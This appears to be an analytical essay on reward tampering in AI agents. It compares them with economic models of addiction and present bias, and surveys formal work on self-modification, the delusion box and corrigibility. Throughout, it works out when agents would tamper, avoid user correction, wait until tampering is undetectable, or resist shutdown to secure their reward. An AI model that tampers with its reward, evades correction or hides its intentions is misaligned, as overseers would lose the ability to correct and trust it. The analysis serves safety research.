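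Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested how well people foresaw changes in a habit as it built up and faded. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, as one would expect if a habit takes time to recover.

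The participants predicted this quite accurately when asked. But they learned about the payments three weeks before these began, and someone who takes the habit into account should have started cutting back immediately, to enter the expensive period with a weaker habit. The participants' advance response was only 12% of what the economists' model implies for people without projection bias, and may have been zero. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people can be aware of a habit and yet consume as if they weren't paying attention to it. The 12% depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how habits fade, and the volunteers weren't typical Americans. Even so, the gap between what participants predicted and what they did suggests that asking an agent to describe the effects of tampering would be a poor test of whether its choices take those effects into account.

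The evidence from handwashing is more favourable. For *Rational Habit Formation* (2022), Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues gave households in rural India soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded each use. Some households also received feedback on their washing, and others received feedback plus tickets they could exchange for household goods. Washing became a habit. According to the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022), households with tickets washed at dinnertime 62% of the time, compared with 36% for those with only a dispenser. The difference lasted several months after the tickets stopped, faded, and then returned the following winter.

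To test foresight, the experimenters told some households two months ahead that monitoring would begin, or that their tickets would triple. Everyone knew that a lottery had picked these households, so the news gave them no reason to think washing was more valuable than they had thought. In an earlier version of the paper, *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (2017), households that expected monitoring washed 39% more in the meantime than those that did not, and the difference grew as the date approached. Households that expected triple tickets did not wash more in advance. That may also have been sensible, because tripling the tickets later raised washing by only 8%, so there was little to prepare for.

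The 39% is suspiciously large, because monitoring raised washing by only 23% compared with a dispenser alone, and people preparing for a change would not normally respond more to the prospect than to the change itself. The two figures come from different comparisons, but some of these households may have been acting as if they were already being monitored. The experiment also involved a good habit, where looking ahead means making an effort now so that things are easier later, whereas looking ahead about a drug means giving up a pleasure.

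Even a clean advance response would show only that α is below 1. Rabin makes this point about smokers who react to future prices. Their reaction rules out complete short-sightedness, but almost any plausible theory of people's mistakes also predicts it. The agent with an α of 0.4 foresees 60% of its own habituation, so it would also prepare for an announced change, but it still starts tampering. These experiments are therefore consistent with people looking ahead to some extent and becoming addicted anyway, which is roughly what Loewenstein and his co-authors propose.

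Experience may not remove the bias. In another experiment they describe, people made offers for an object on behalf of a buyer, and at first offered too little because they underestimated how attached its owners were to it. Their offers improved over five rounds with feedback, but were too low again when the experimenters swapped the object for another of similar value. The participants had learned what to offer for the first object, but not that ownership changes how people value things. People avoid some of these errors with rules, such as never shopping on an empty stomach. An agent that knew its forecasts were unreliable could likewise adopt a rule against tampering, even if it couldn't predict how bad tampering would be.

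### Whether a machine would habituate at all

A machine could make the same forecasting error. If it learned to predict its rewards almost entirely from periods before it habituated, it would have little data on its rewards afterward and might well assume they would be similar. A more basic doubt is whether a machine would habituate at all.

In people, tolerance comes from the body's response to a drug, but the definition of reward tampering doesn't imply a similar response. An agent that overwrites a stored number with 14 will read 14 however many times it has done so before, just as the special tile in *AIXIjs* never gives less reward. If designers built in some form of tolerance, an agent able to alter its reward might also be able to alter the part that produces tolerance.

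An agent that can do both gets 14 from tampering in every period and 10 from work, so it tampers whatever its discount factor. This removes the main deterrent in the economic model. Better foresight no longer helps, because correct forecasts now lead the agent to tamper.

The agent doesn't have to remove all of its tolerance. Suppose it can undo a share r of the drop from 14 to 7, so that tampering gives a habituated agent 7 + 7r. With γ at 0.9, tampering forever is worth 77 + 63r, which beats work if r is above 0.365. The calculation is the same as for projection bias. An agent that underestimates the drop by 40% and one that can really reduce it by 40% both expect 102.2, so both start tampering. The agent that modified itself gets that amount, but the biased agent gets only 77.

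The prospect of removing tolerance later also affects what an agent does now. Suppose an agent with γ at 0.9 knows that from some future date it will be able to remove its tolerance completely without giving anything up. Its best plan is to work until the last period before that date and then tamper for good. Until then it behaves exactly like an agent that has decided never to tamper, so a long record of honest work would give its designers very little evidence about whether it will tamper later.

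All this assumes that habituation is the only drawback of tampering. An agent that expected its operators to notice and switch it off would have a reason not to tamper even if its tolerance were removed.

Designers could try to deter tampering by building in tolerance, so that the agent is rewarded only for exceeding what it is used to. Loewenstein and colleagues use a formula of this type for people, in which utility depends on consumption minus the habit stock. In the simplest version, the agent's reward is this period's signal minus last period's. An agent that works steadily for a signal of 10 gets 0 each period. If it tampers and raises the signal to 14, it gets 4 once and 0 after that. The agent becomes completely tolerant of the higher signal, but it still tampers, because getting 4 once is better than getting 0 in every period. If it can set the signal as high as it likes, it can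 also raise it by 4 every period and get 4 each time, like an addict who keeps increasing the dose. So tolerance deters tampering only if it leaves the agent worse off than if it had kept working.

Rewards defined as relief of a need do better. Keramati and Gutkin proposed one modelled on hunger and thirst, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) analyses a reward of this type for an artificial agent in two small puzzle worlds. The agent has three needs, each a number between 0 and 1 that grows slightly at every step unless something relieves it. The agent's total drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the needs, and its reward at each step is the fall in D. Each need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The agent can tamper by pressing a button that sets all three needs to zero.

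The first press gives a reward of 0.75, and a second press straight afterwards gives nothing, because no need is left to relieve. Waiting for the needs to return doesn't help either. If each grows to 0.1, D rises to 0.03, so the agent loses 0.03 in reward, and pressing the button only recovers that loss. Over a whole episode the rewards add up to D at the start minus D at the end, so the total can't exceed 0.75, however often the agent tampers. Deliberately raising its own needs would fail for the same reason. This is closer to satiation than to a drug user's tolerance, and resembles Olds's rat with the septal electrode, which had its fill of stimulation within a day.

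Because relief is capped, a separate reward for completing the task can outweigh it. In the 200 layouts of each puzzle that Metoyer checked, an agent that ignored the task could get at most 0.75, while one that pressed the button once or twice and also solved the puzzle could get at least 1.46. So the best plan includes a little tampering but still completes the task. In a simplified version of one puzzle, the button added less than 0.05 to what the agent could get without it, and a penalty of 0.04 per press removed tampering from the best plan. These results describe the best possible plan, which the learning programs Metoyer trained often failed to find.

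The ceiling also depends on what the agent can change. Metoyer's button alters the needs, which are inputs to the reward function, but not the function itself. An agent that could edit the function might delete the penalty for growing needs and keep the reward for relieving them. It could then let its needs build up, press the button, and get the full reward for relieving them every time.

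## Which utility function judges the tampered future

An agent that considers editing its own reward function can score the result with its current function or the edited one, and the two scores can differ greatly.

The difference shows in a small game from a reader's comment on Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions*, a post about idealised agents whose utility functions can change. An agent chooses A or B, then chooses again. It knows in advance that a program will change its payoffs between the two choices.

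| Choices | Old payoff | New payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

With the new payoffs, the agent will choose B second whatever it chose first. An agent that scores the game by the new payoffs therefore starts with A and gets 10. An agent that scores it by the old payoffs and foresees its second choice starts with B, because it prefers 1 to −1. An agent that scores it by the old payoffs but expects to keep following them also starts with A, expecting 10, but gets −1.

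### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro's claim that advanced systems will protect their utility functions concerns agents that judge the future by their present utility function. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines an arsonist giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then spend its whole future working against what it cares about now, so it has good reason to guard against the change. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives a milder example, in which a chess robot resists having checkers added to its utility function because it would then play less chess.

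Omohundro allows some exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save memory if it expects never to use that part. It might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, and reveal this to deter attackers. An agent's utility function could also refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing the value zero where the function used to be. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds bargains made under pressure. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and one defeated in war might give up some of its goals to avoid being destroyed. In all these cases the agent judges the change by the utility function it has before making it.

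*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Giving up a goal makes the agent worse at achieving it, but once the goal is gone, the agent no longer has a reason to pursue it. So the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it still has.

This objection is about what is rational, so we can't use it to predict what a particular program will do. If designers build a program to score every later period with today's function, it will avoid changes that lower that score. A program built to score each later period with the function it will have by then may accept the same changes, and it will be maximising just as consistently.

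### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and looked for cases where it fails. In each period, their agent acts on the world and also picks its next utility function, which may be the same as its current one. Utility in any period is between 0 and 1.

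Suppose the agent is deciding in period 1. Let u₁ be its present function, u₂ the function it picks for period 2, and so on, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be everything that has happened by the end of periods 1, 2 and 3. A hedonistic agent values a plan at

u₂(x₁) + γu₃(x₂) + γ²u₄(x₃) + …

It scores each period with the function it has picked by the end of that period. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present function throughout:

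u₁(x₁) + γu₁(x₂) + γ²u₁(x₃) + …

An ignorant agent assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, even if it changes its utility function. A realistic agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever utility function it has by then.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which its utility function returns unchanged. A bug in the interface lets the agent enter a command that makes its utility 1 whatever happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each period is one game, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the agent wins 60% of its games. It can enter the command without disturbing the current game, but afterwards it plays at random and always loses. With γ at 0.9, the agents value their options as follows.

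| Agent | Keep the function | Rewrite the function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function in any environment and for any discount factor γ (their Theorem 14). Utility can't exceed 1 in any period, so no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A utility function that always returns 1 reaches this maximum.

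Foresight alone does not prevent the hedonistic agent from tampering. As the paper first defines it, the agent fails to foresee how the rewrite will change its later moves, but Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that an equivalent theorem holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts those moves correctly. In the example, such an agent predicts that it will lose every game after the current one and that its new function will score every loss as 1, so rewriting is still worth 10.

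The paper is less definite about what the hedonistic agent does next. It might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being switched off.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to entering the command, because two plans that differ only in a self-modification look equally good to it (Theorem 15). It may therefore damage itself by accident. The paper counts a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer as self-modification. Better foresight does help here, since the agent would avoid the rock if it realised how the collision would affect its later choices.

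The realistic agent keeps its original utility function, u₁, or changes it only in ways that do no harm as judged by u₁ (Theorem 16). The proof takes one period at a time. If a new function would make the agent act worse, as judged by u₁, in some situation that could arise, adopting it would be worth less than keeping u₁, so an agent that maximises this value would not adopt it. Any function it does adopt must therefore lead it to act as well as before, as judged by u₁, and the same argument then applies in the next period. The agent can still make its program faster, for example, if it would take equally good actions.

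Hibbard (2012) had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, assuming that the agent modifies itself only if it strictly gains. That assumption is convenient because it also stops an ignorant agent from modifying itself when it sees no difference between the options. Theorem 16 holds without that assumption, so the realistic agent's modifications are harmless no matter how it breaks ties.

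Heinisch discusses a less generous offer, the Simpleton Gambit, which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring devised. The agent can have maximum utility in every later period if it agrees to become a machine that always takes the same action. An agent that scores each period by the utility function it has in that period will accept if the later gain outweighs any immediate loss. Suppose that by accepting, the chess agent loses its current game's utility of 0.6 but raises its utility from 0.6 to 1 in every later game. It accepts if 0.4γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 0.6, which happens when γ is above 0.6. Because the gain comes later, a patient agent accepts and an impatient one refuses. This reverses the running example, in which a patient agent refuses to tamper because the harm comes later.

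### Agents that keep to their current reward function

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learners. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the states of the world, and let θ₁, θ₂ and so on be the settings of the reward function in each period. A standard learner in period 1 maximises

R(S₂; θ₂) + R(S₃; θ₃) + …

so it can gain by changing the later settings. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises

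R(S₂; θ₁) + R(S₃; θ₁) + …

The agent predicts the states its actions will lead to and scores them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this design to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its reward function. This assumes the agent has a reward function that it consults when it plans, which trained language models may not have.

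The agent may still act inconsistently over time, because its settings can change and it always uses the latest ones. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues consider both agents that take this inconsistency into account when they plan and agents that ignore it. The first kind is the same as the realistic agent. The second is much like the ignorant agent, since it plans as if it will control all its later actions and choose them using today's settings.

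In their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the settings wrongly favour rocks until the user corrects them. A current-reward-function agent that considers its time-inconsistency foresees that it will collect diamonds once corrected. Its current settings give each diamond a reward of -1, so it walks around the user and collects rocks. It also stays off the tiles that change the settings, so it doesn't rewrite its reward function, but it still tampers by avoiding correction.

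The agent that ignores its time-inconsistency sets off for the rocks too. It expects to go on collecting them whether or not the user changes its settings, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It walks past the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds instead, as the user intended. It doesn't step on the tiles either, since changing its settings wouldn't improve its score. But this result depends partly on the layout of the grid, because an agent that is indifferent to correction won't take a detour to get it.

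The claim that a current-reward-function agent wants at most to preserve its reward function depends on three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could see it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate, much as in Omohundro's example of deterrence.
- It carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction.
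- It scores only the state of the world, not which reward function the agent has. This rules out the self-referential functions among Omohundro's exceptions.

If an agent ignores its time-inconsistency, the assumptions about privacy and about what the function scores are enough to remove any reason for it to influence its reward function. Everitt and colleagues admit that many real settings won't fully satisfy the assumptions.

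Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets them correct it. Protection is useful if they are sure the function is right, but a realistic agent will also defend a mistaken one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues add that such an agent may modify itself to stop learning new values or exploring, if learning or exploring lowers its expected utility as measured by its present function.

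Designers might make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Earlier analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite suggest that some versions of SARSA, which estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, may naturally account for time-inconsistency. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, may ignore it.

An agent could also have a positive reason to seek correction. Everitt and colleagues describe one that tries to maximise the intended reward without knowing what it is, and treats the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the gridworld, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the correction is trustworthy. But it might ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative, or interrogate the user by force to find out more.

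### Where the rational addict fits

Becker and Murphy's consumer resembles the hedonistic agent. He values next year's dose by the satisfaction it will give him next year, after his tastes have adapted, and he foresees how they will adapt. But he can change his tastes only by raising or lowering his habit stock S, and in the running example a higher stock reduces the payoff from both working and tampering. A hedonistic agent with only these options would behave the same way. It is certain to tamper only if it can also adopt a utility function that always gives it the maximum.

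The addict also fits the description of a realistic agent. Stigler and Becker treat tastes as fixed, so S is an input to a utility function that stays the same even if the consumer becomes badly addicted. The agent in the running example with γ at 0.5 could likewise preserve its utility function and still tamper permanently, because the satisfaction it gets from tampering counts as utility under that function. Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out, because it only concerns changes to the function.

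In the 2013 note that compares rats with reinforcement learners, Hibbard gives a different reason for staying off drugs. He avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife and others close to him, which he cares about now. Like Gandhi with the pill, he judges the change by his present values. He would refuse even a drug that kept its users perfectly content for life, for the sake of the people he would neglect. A rational addict would count that contentment in the drug's favour and might well take it.

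In the running example, judging by today's function is less safe than judging by tomorrow's satisfaction if today's function measures satisfaction, although the preceding point seems to suggest the opposite. A fresh agent that scores every later period at today's rates, 10 for work and 14 for tampering, values steady tampering at 140 and steady work at 100 when γ is 0.9. It therefore tampers, and would at any discount factor.

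This way of scoring uses the same arithmetic as complete projection bias (α = 1). Economists treat that bias as a forecasting mistake, whereas a current-reward-function agent uses its present standards by design. An agent that correctly foresaw its habituation would value steady tampering at 77. Freezing the function therefore leaves out the expected habituation, which was the only thing deterring this agent from tampering.

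A habituated agent that froze its utility function would score work at 2 and tampering at 7 in every period, so it would never quit tampering, however patient it was.

The result changes if the frozen function scores the task instead, for example by giving 10 for a period of work and 0 for a period of tampering.

| What the fresh agent scores, with γ = 0.9 | Always work | Always tamper |
|---|---|---|
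| Later satisfaction, allowing for habituation | 100 | 77 |
| Later satisfaction, if it can edit its function to keep getting 14 | 100 | 140 |
| Satisfaction at today's rates | 100 | 140 |
| Task results | 100 | 0 |

An agent whose utility function scores task results will work on the task at any discount factor, because tampering brings it no gain, even immediately. Preserving that function keeps the agent working on the task, since only a change to the function could make tampering attractive.

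Omohundro's chess machine has no reason to alter its win counter if its utility is the number of games it actually wins. If its utility were the number in the counter, it could raise that number without playing, which he compares to a rat pressing a lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. The agent that Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe has the more vulnerable kind of utility function, since its utility is the reward it receives. They acknowledge in a footnote that a realistic version would leave that function alone but might still alter the chessboard program to report wins it hadn't earned.

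### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau study this second route to tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They ask which idealised agents would use a delusion box, a device an agent can program to control what it observes.

A reinforcement learner would use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes and it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1. It doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Suppose it believes the box exists with probability P and, if so, expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per period. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get the maximum reward if there were no box. So it uses the box if P is above 1/(2 − r), or about 0.67 when r is 0.5.

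An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes would also use the box. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of reaching the goal halves with each step. If the agent needs 10 steps to reach the goal honestly but 3 to fake the right observations, it will use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations would use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because it would learn little from a box it had programmed itself.

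These agents don't rewrite their utility functions, so freezing the functions would not stop them. Ring and Orseau say that the design of the Gödel machine, from which current-reward-function agents originated, would not prevent an agent from using the box.

Ring and Orseau also compare the agents with drug users. The reinforcement learner can set its reward to 1 and leave its other observations unchanged, so it can still reason and learn about the world. Agents that seek a goal or accurate predictions have to replace their other observations as well, which blinds them to the world and makes them more like human drug users. If the world can also alter the agent's program, then under some simplifying conditions a reinforcement learner's best plan is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is its program's survival. Such an agent could be more troublesome if it can still reason clearly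 than if it is incapacitated.

Hibbard's reply in *Model-based Utility Functions* is to have the agent compute utility from the state of the world according to a model, rather than directly from its observations. The agent first learns this model from its observations and actions. Hibbard says he relies on his own mental model in the same way when he can't see or hear his dogs. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and is content that they are happy.

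In one of his worked examples, the world contains three yes-or-no variables that run through a repeating cycle, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. The agent observes two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also set its own observations to anything. But if it did, it would miss the disruptions and its guesses would get worse, so it leaves its observations alone.

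Hibbard's other example uses a variable that the agent can observe directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 for each correct prediction. By observing the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it deludes itself, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5.

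In both examples, the agent avoids delusion because it needs information to do well. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a perfectly predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. It would then have no reason to use the box or to avoid it. He also concedes that he has given examples rather than a general proof, and that designers would have to describe what they care about well enough for the agent to find it in a model it hasn't yet learned. For example, the agent can't apply a utility function that depends on John Smith's health if nothing in its model matches John Smith.

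A utility function based on the state of the world can also favour delusion directly. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that Hibbard's argument needs the assumption that utility doesn't depend on the agent's self-delusion. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, so a badly chosen function could reward the agent for having deluded sensors.

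Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's proposal into a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input. In their gridworld with fake diamonds, the agent can remove the fakes from its camera and see clearly again, so it has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. A reward function based on those beliefs could reward the agent only for real diamonds.

The reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent represents 90% confidence that it is in state 1, and 10% that it is in state 2, as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If further training leads it to write the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its model of the world from changing, or change its reward function to match. An agent that ignores this possibility won't resist the training, but its designers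 will have to update the reward function to match as the agent learns.

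## Patience and present bias

In rational addiction theory, patience protects people from harmful habits because the pleasure of a dose comes before the harm. The same is true in the running example, where the agent habituates. A fresh agent starts tampering if its discount factor γ is below 4/7 and works if γ is higher. Patience has a different effect on an agent that values the reward signal itself and gets the full signal however often it tampers.

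### Patience without habituation

Suppose tampering pays 14 in every period, but each period of tampering carries a chance h that the agent loses all its later reward, perhaps because its operators notice and switch it off. Work pays 10 and carries no risk. The agent receives the next 14 only with probability 1 − h, so the risk works like extra discounting. Steady tampering is worth

14 + 14γ(1 − h) + 14γ²(1 − h)² + … = 14/(1 − γ(1 − h))

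Steady work is worth 10/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore the better choice if 14(1 − γ) > 10(1 − γ + γh), which simplifies to

h < 0.4(1 − γ)/γ

| Discount factor | Highest risk per period at which the agent tampers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 4.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.04% |

A patient agent has more future reward to lose, so it demands more safety before it tampers. But patience doesn't make it care about the task, so if h is zero, it tampers at any discount factor.

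Patience also makes the agent more willing to wait until tampering is safe. Suppose an agent that starts tampering now faces an h of 0.3% in every period, but one that first works for n periods can then tamper without risk. With γ at 0.99, tampering at once is worth about 1,079, while working for n periods and then tampering for good is worth 1,000 + 400 × 0.99ⁿ. Waiting is better if n is at most 160. With γ at 0.9, tampering at once is worth 136.3 and waiting even one period is worth 136, so the agent doesn't wait. An impatient agent is thus more likely to tamper while people can still catch it.

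The calculation slightly overstates how much patience deters tampering, because it treats work as risk-free. Developers retire and replace AI systems that have done nothing wrong. If a working agent has a 1% chance per period of losing all later reward, then with γ at 0.99 it will accept a risk of up to 1.8% from tampering, compared with 0.4% if work were risk-free. As γ approaches 1, this limit approaches 1.4 times the risk from work rather than zero. If tampering could make the agent's future safer than work does, even a perfectly patient agent would tamper.

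### Would such an agent secure its reward first?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that reward hacking might be more severe in agents that act over longer timescales, and that an agent that had found an easy source of reward wouldn't be inclined to stop using it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, develops this into an argument about loss of control. It compares the agent to a bear cub whose trainer rewards it with fish. Once the bear is full-grown and understands its own strength, it can take the fish. Similarly, an agent that understands its training may conclude that every past success came down to a high number in a memory location, and that it could put the number there itself.

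To keep the high numbers coming, the agent would then have reason to stop people from switching it off or undoing the tampering, and to secure the electricity and spare parts its computer needs. Bengio and colleagues rely here on a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Bengio and colleagues report that the paper shows, under mild assumptions, that tampering combined with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximising long-term expected reward, if the agent can carry it out. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne wrote in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

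The argument assumes that the computer storing the reward is part of the world the agent can affect, and that the agent understands this and is capable enough to act on it. It also assumes that the agent maximises reward summed "from now to the end of times", which amounts to extreme patience. The argument depends heavily on this last assumption. In the example above, the agent with γ at 0.9 wouldn't give up even one period of tampering to remove a 0.3% risk, so it would hardly take on a long and demanding project to do so. Bengio and colleagues themselves suggest limiting an AI to short-horizon planning as one way to make dangerous plans less likely. The drawback is that a short-sighted agent tampers at higher levels of risk, although with less preparation.

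A more basic doubt is whether a trained agent would aim at reward at all. Cohen was asked about this in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and if the agent never had a chance to tamper during training, "do the task" and "get the reward" fit its experience equally well. Bengio and colleagues reply that tampering is the only correct way to generalise from that experience. Tampering is correct if the measure is expected reward, but the dispute is about whether the agent will adopt that measure.

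Mathematical work on very patient agents partly supports the argument. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies agents that maximise average reward, which is the limit as γ approaches 1, and finds that for most reward functions they would tend to prevent people from deactivating them if they could. This result doesn't depend on tampering. But it concerns reward functions in general, whereas designers try to pick good ones. According to the same work, nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking agents would take power from others.

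### Which kinds of discounting keep to a plan

So far the agents have all used a constant discount factor, so their later selves agree with their plans. Many people don't discount this way. They would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use this example in *Time Consistent Discounting* to introduce a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz. He showed that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, constant discounting is the only kind that never leads an agent to change its plan.

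To see why, let D(t) be the weight on a reward t periods away. Today the agent uses the ratio D(t + 1)/D(t) to compare a reward t periods away with one a period later. When the earlier reward arrives, it uses D(1)/D(0) to compare the same two rewards. If these ratios differ, the agent will rank some pairs of rewards one way today and the opposite way when the earlier reward arrives. To rule out such reversals, the ratios must be equal for every t, so each extra period of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, γ.

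Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents whose discounting also changes with age, such as people who become less short-sighted as they grow older. Such an agent is time-consistent if and only if, at every age, its weights on the remaining periods are proportional to the weights it started with. An agent that cares equally about every period up to a fixed date, and not at all about later ones, meets this condition. The perfectly patient agent that works until its last period and then tampers is an example, so it never changes its plan.

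An agent that always looks the same number of periods ahead doesn't meet the condition. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that looks only two steps ahead always sees a larger reward one step later, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 collects the reward of 3/4 at the third step.

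Inconsistency of this kind can also prevent tampering. Suppose the agent in the running example counts this period and the next equally and ignores everything after that. When it is fresh, its best plan is to work now and tamper next period, which gives 10 + 14 = 24. In the next period it makes the same plan, so it never tampers even though it always intends to. An outside observer would see only an agent doing its job.

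Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, so they discount in this inconsistent way. Lattimore and Hutter say this seldom causes serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards like those in their example. They also prove that an agent's loss from changing its plans is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next, plus small terms for the distant future. An agent therefore loses little from rounding errors, or from cutting off its search if the cutoff is far enough ahead.

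### Present bias and the naive agent

To model people who give in to temptation, economists often add a single number to constant discounting. With present bias β, an agent maximises

u₀ + β(γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …)

With γ at 0.9 and β at 0.5, the weights on successive periods are 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645 and so on. The next period counts for less than half as much as this one, but each later period counts for 90% as much as the one before it. The agent is therefore much more impatient when choosing between now and the next period than when choosing between two later periods, so it always plans to be more patient in the future than it is now.

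In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (2002), O'Donoghue and Rabin apply this formula to a person who decides in each period whether to take a drug. As in Becker and Murphy's model, past use makes him worse off and increases his desire for the next dose. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare naive people, who expect to act without bias from tomorrow on, with sophisticated people, who know they won't.

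Suppose the agent in the running example is naive, with γ at 0.9 and β at 0.5. To this agent, working in every period looks worth 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55. Tampering once, quitting in the next period and then working for good looks worth 14 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 2 + 81) = 55.4.

| State | Plan | Looks worth |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Always work | 55 |
| Fresh | Tamper once, then quit | 55.4 |
| Fresh | Always tamper | 45.5 |
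| Habituated | Quit now | 47 |
| Habituated | Tamper once more, then quit | 48.4 |
| Habituated | Always tamper | 38.5 |

The fresh agent tampers, intending to quit in the next period. When that period comes, quitting immediately looks worth 47 and quitting one period later looks worth 48.4, so the agent postpones. It faces the same choice in every later period and postpones each time. It therefore tampers forever, which it has always considered the worst of the three plans.

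Unlike an agent with projection bias, this present-biased agent correctly forecasts its own habituation and is wrong only about what it will choose. An agent with a constant γ of 0.5 also tampers forever, but it planned to and does not want to stop.

The naive agent only narrowly prefers to start tampering, and a worse withdrawal would deter it. If a habituated agent's reward for work were 1 instead of 2, a fresh agent would value tampering once and then quitting at 54.95, so it would work instead. A habituated agent would still keep putting off quitting, because it would value quitting now at 46 and later at 47.95. O'Donoghue and Rabin find more generally that strong habit formation discourages naive people from experimenting briefly, because they expect withdrawal afterward, but makes them more likely to put off quitting once addicted.

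A large enough temporary temptation can overcome this deterrent. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, γ is 0.9, β is 0.5 and abstaining while unaddicted is worth 0. The first dose is worth 8, perhaps because the person is young or going through a crisis, but any later dose would be worth only 1 to someone unaddicted. An addicted person gets −2 from another dose and −12 from abstaining for one period, after which he is no longer addicted. A naive person expects to quit right after the first dose. He discounts the period of withdrawal to 0.45 × 12 = 5.4, which is less than 8, so he takes the dose, and then never quits. Someone without present bias discounts the withdrawal only to 10.8, so he abstains.

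Present bias also makes a patient agent that doesn't habituate less cautious. Suppose γ is 0.99, β is 0.5, tampering always gives a reward of 14, and each act of tampering carries a 0.6% chance of losing all later reward. An unbiased agent would work, because the most risk it would accept is 0.4%. The biased agent gives its whole future half as much weight, so it would accept a risk of up to 0.8% for a single act of tampering. If it is naive, it tampers in every period, each time expecting to work from then on. After 100 periods, there is a 45% chance that it has lost all later reward. By its own long-run measure, which leaves out β, tampering in every period was worth 878 at the start, compared with 1,000 for steady work.

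### Does it help to foresee one's own weakness?

A sophisticated agent has the same preferences as a naive one, but it knows that its later selves will be biased too. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) traces this distinction to Strotz. He contrasted a "spendthrift", who keeps making and dropping plans, with a "thrift", who makes only plans that later selves will carry out. The thrift treats those later selves like the other players in a game.

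In the running example, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, tampering gives a fresh agent 4 more than work does in the current period. The agent weighs this gain against the loss from the next period on, which it discounts by βγ = 0.45. The size of that loss depends on how the agent expects to behave later.

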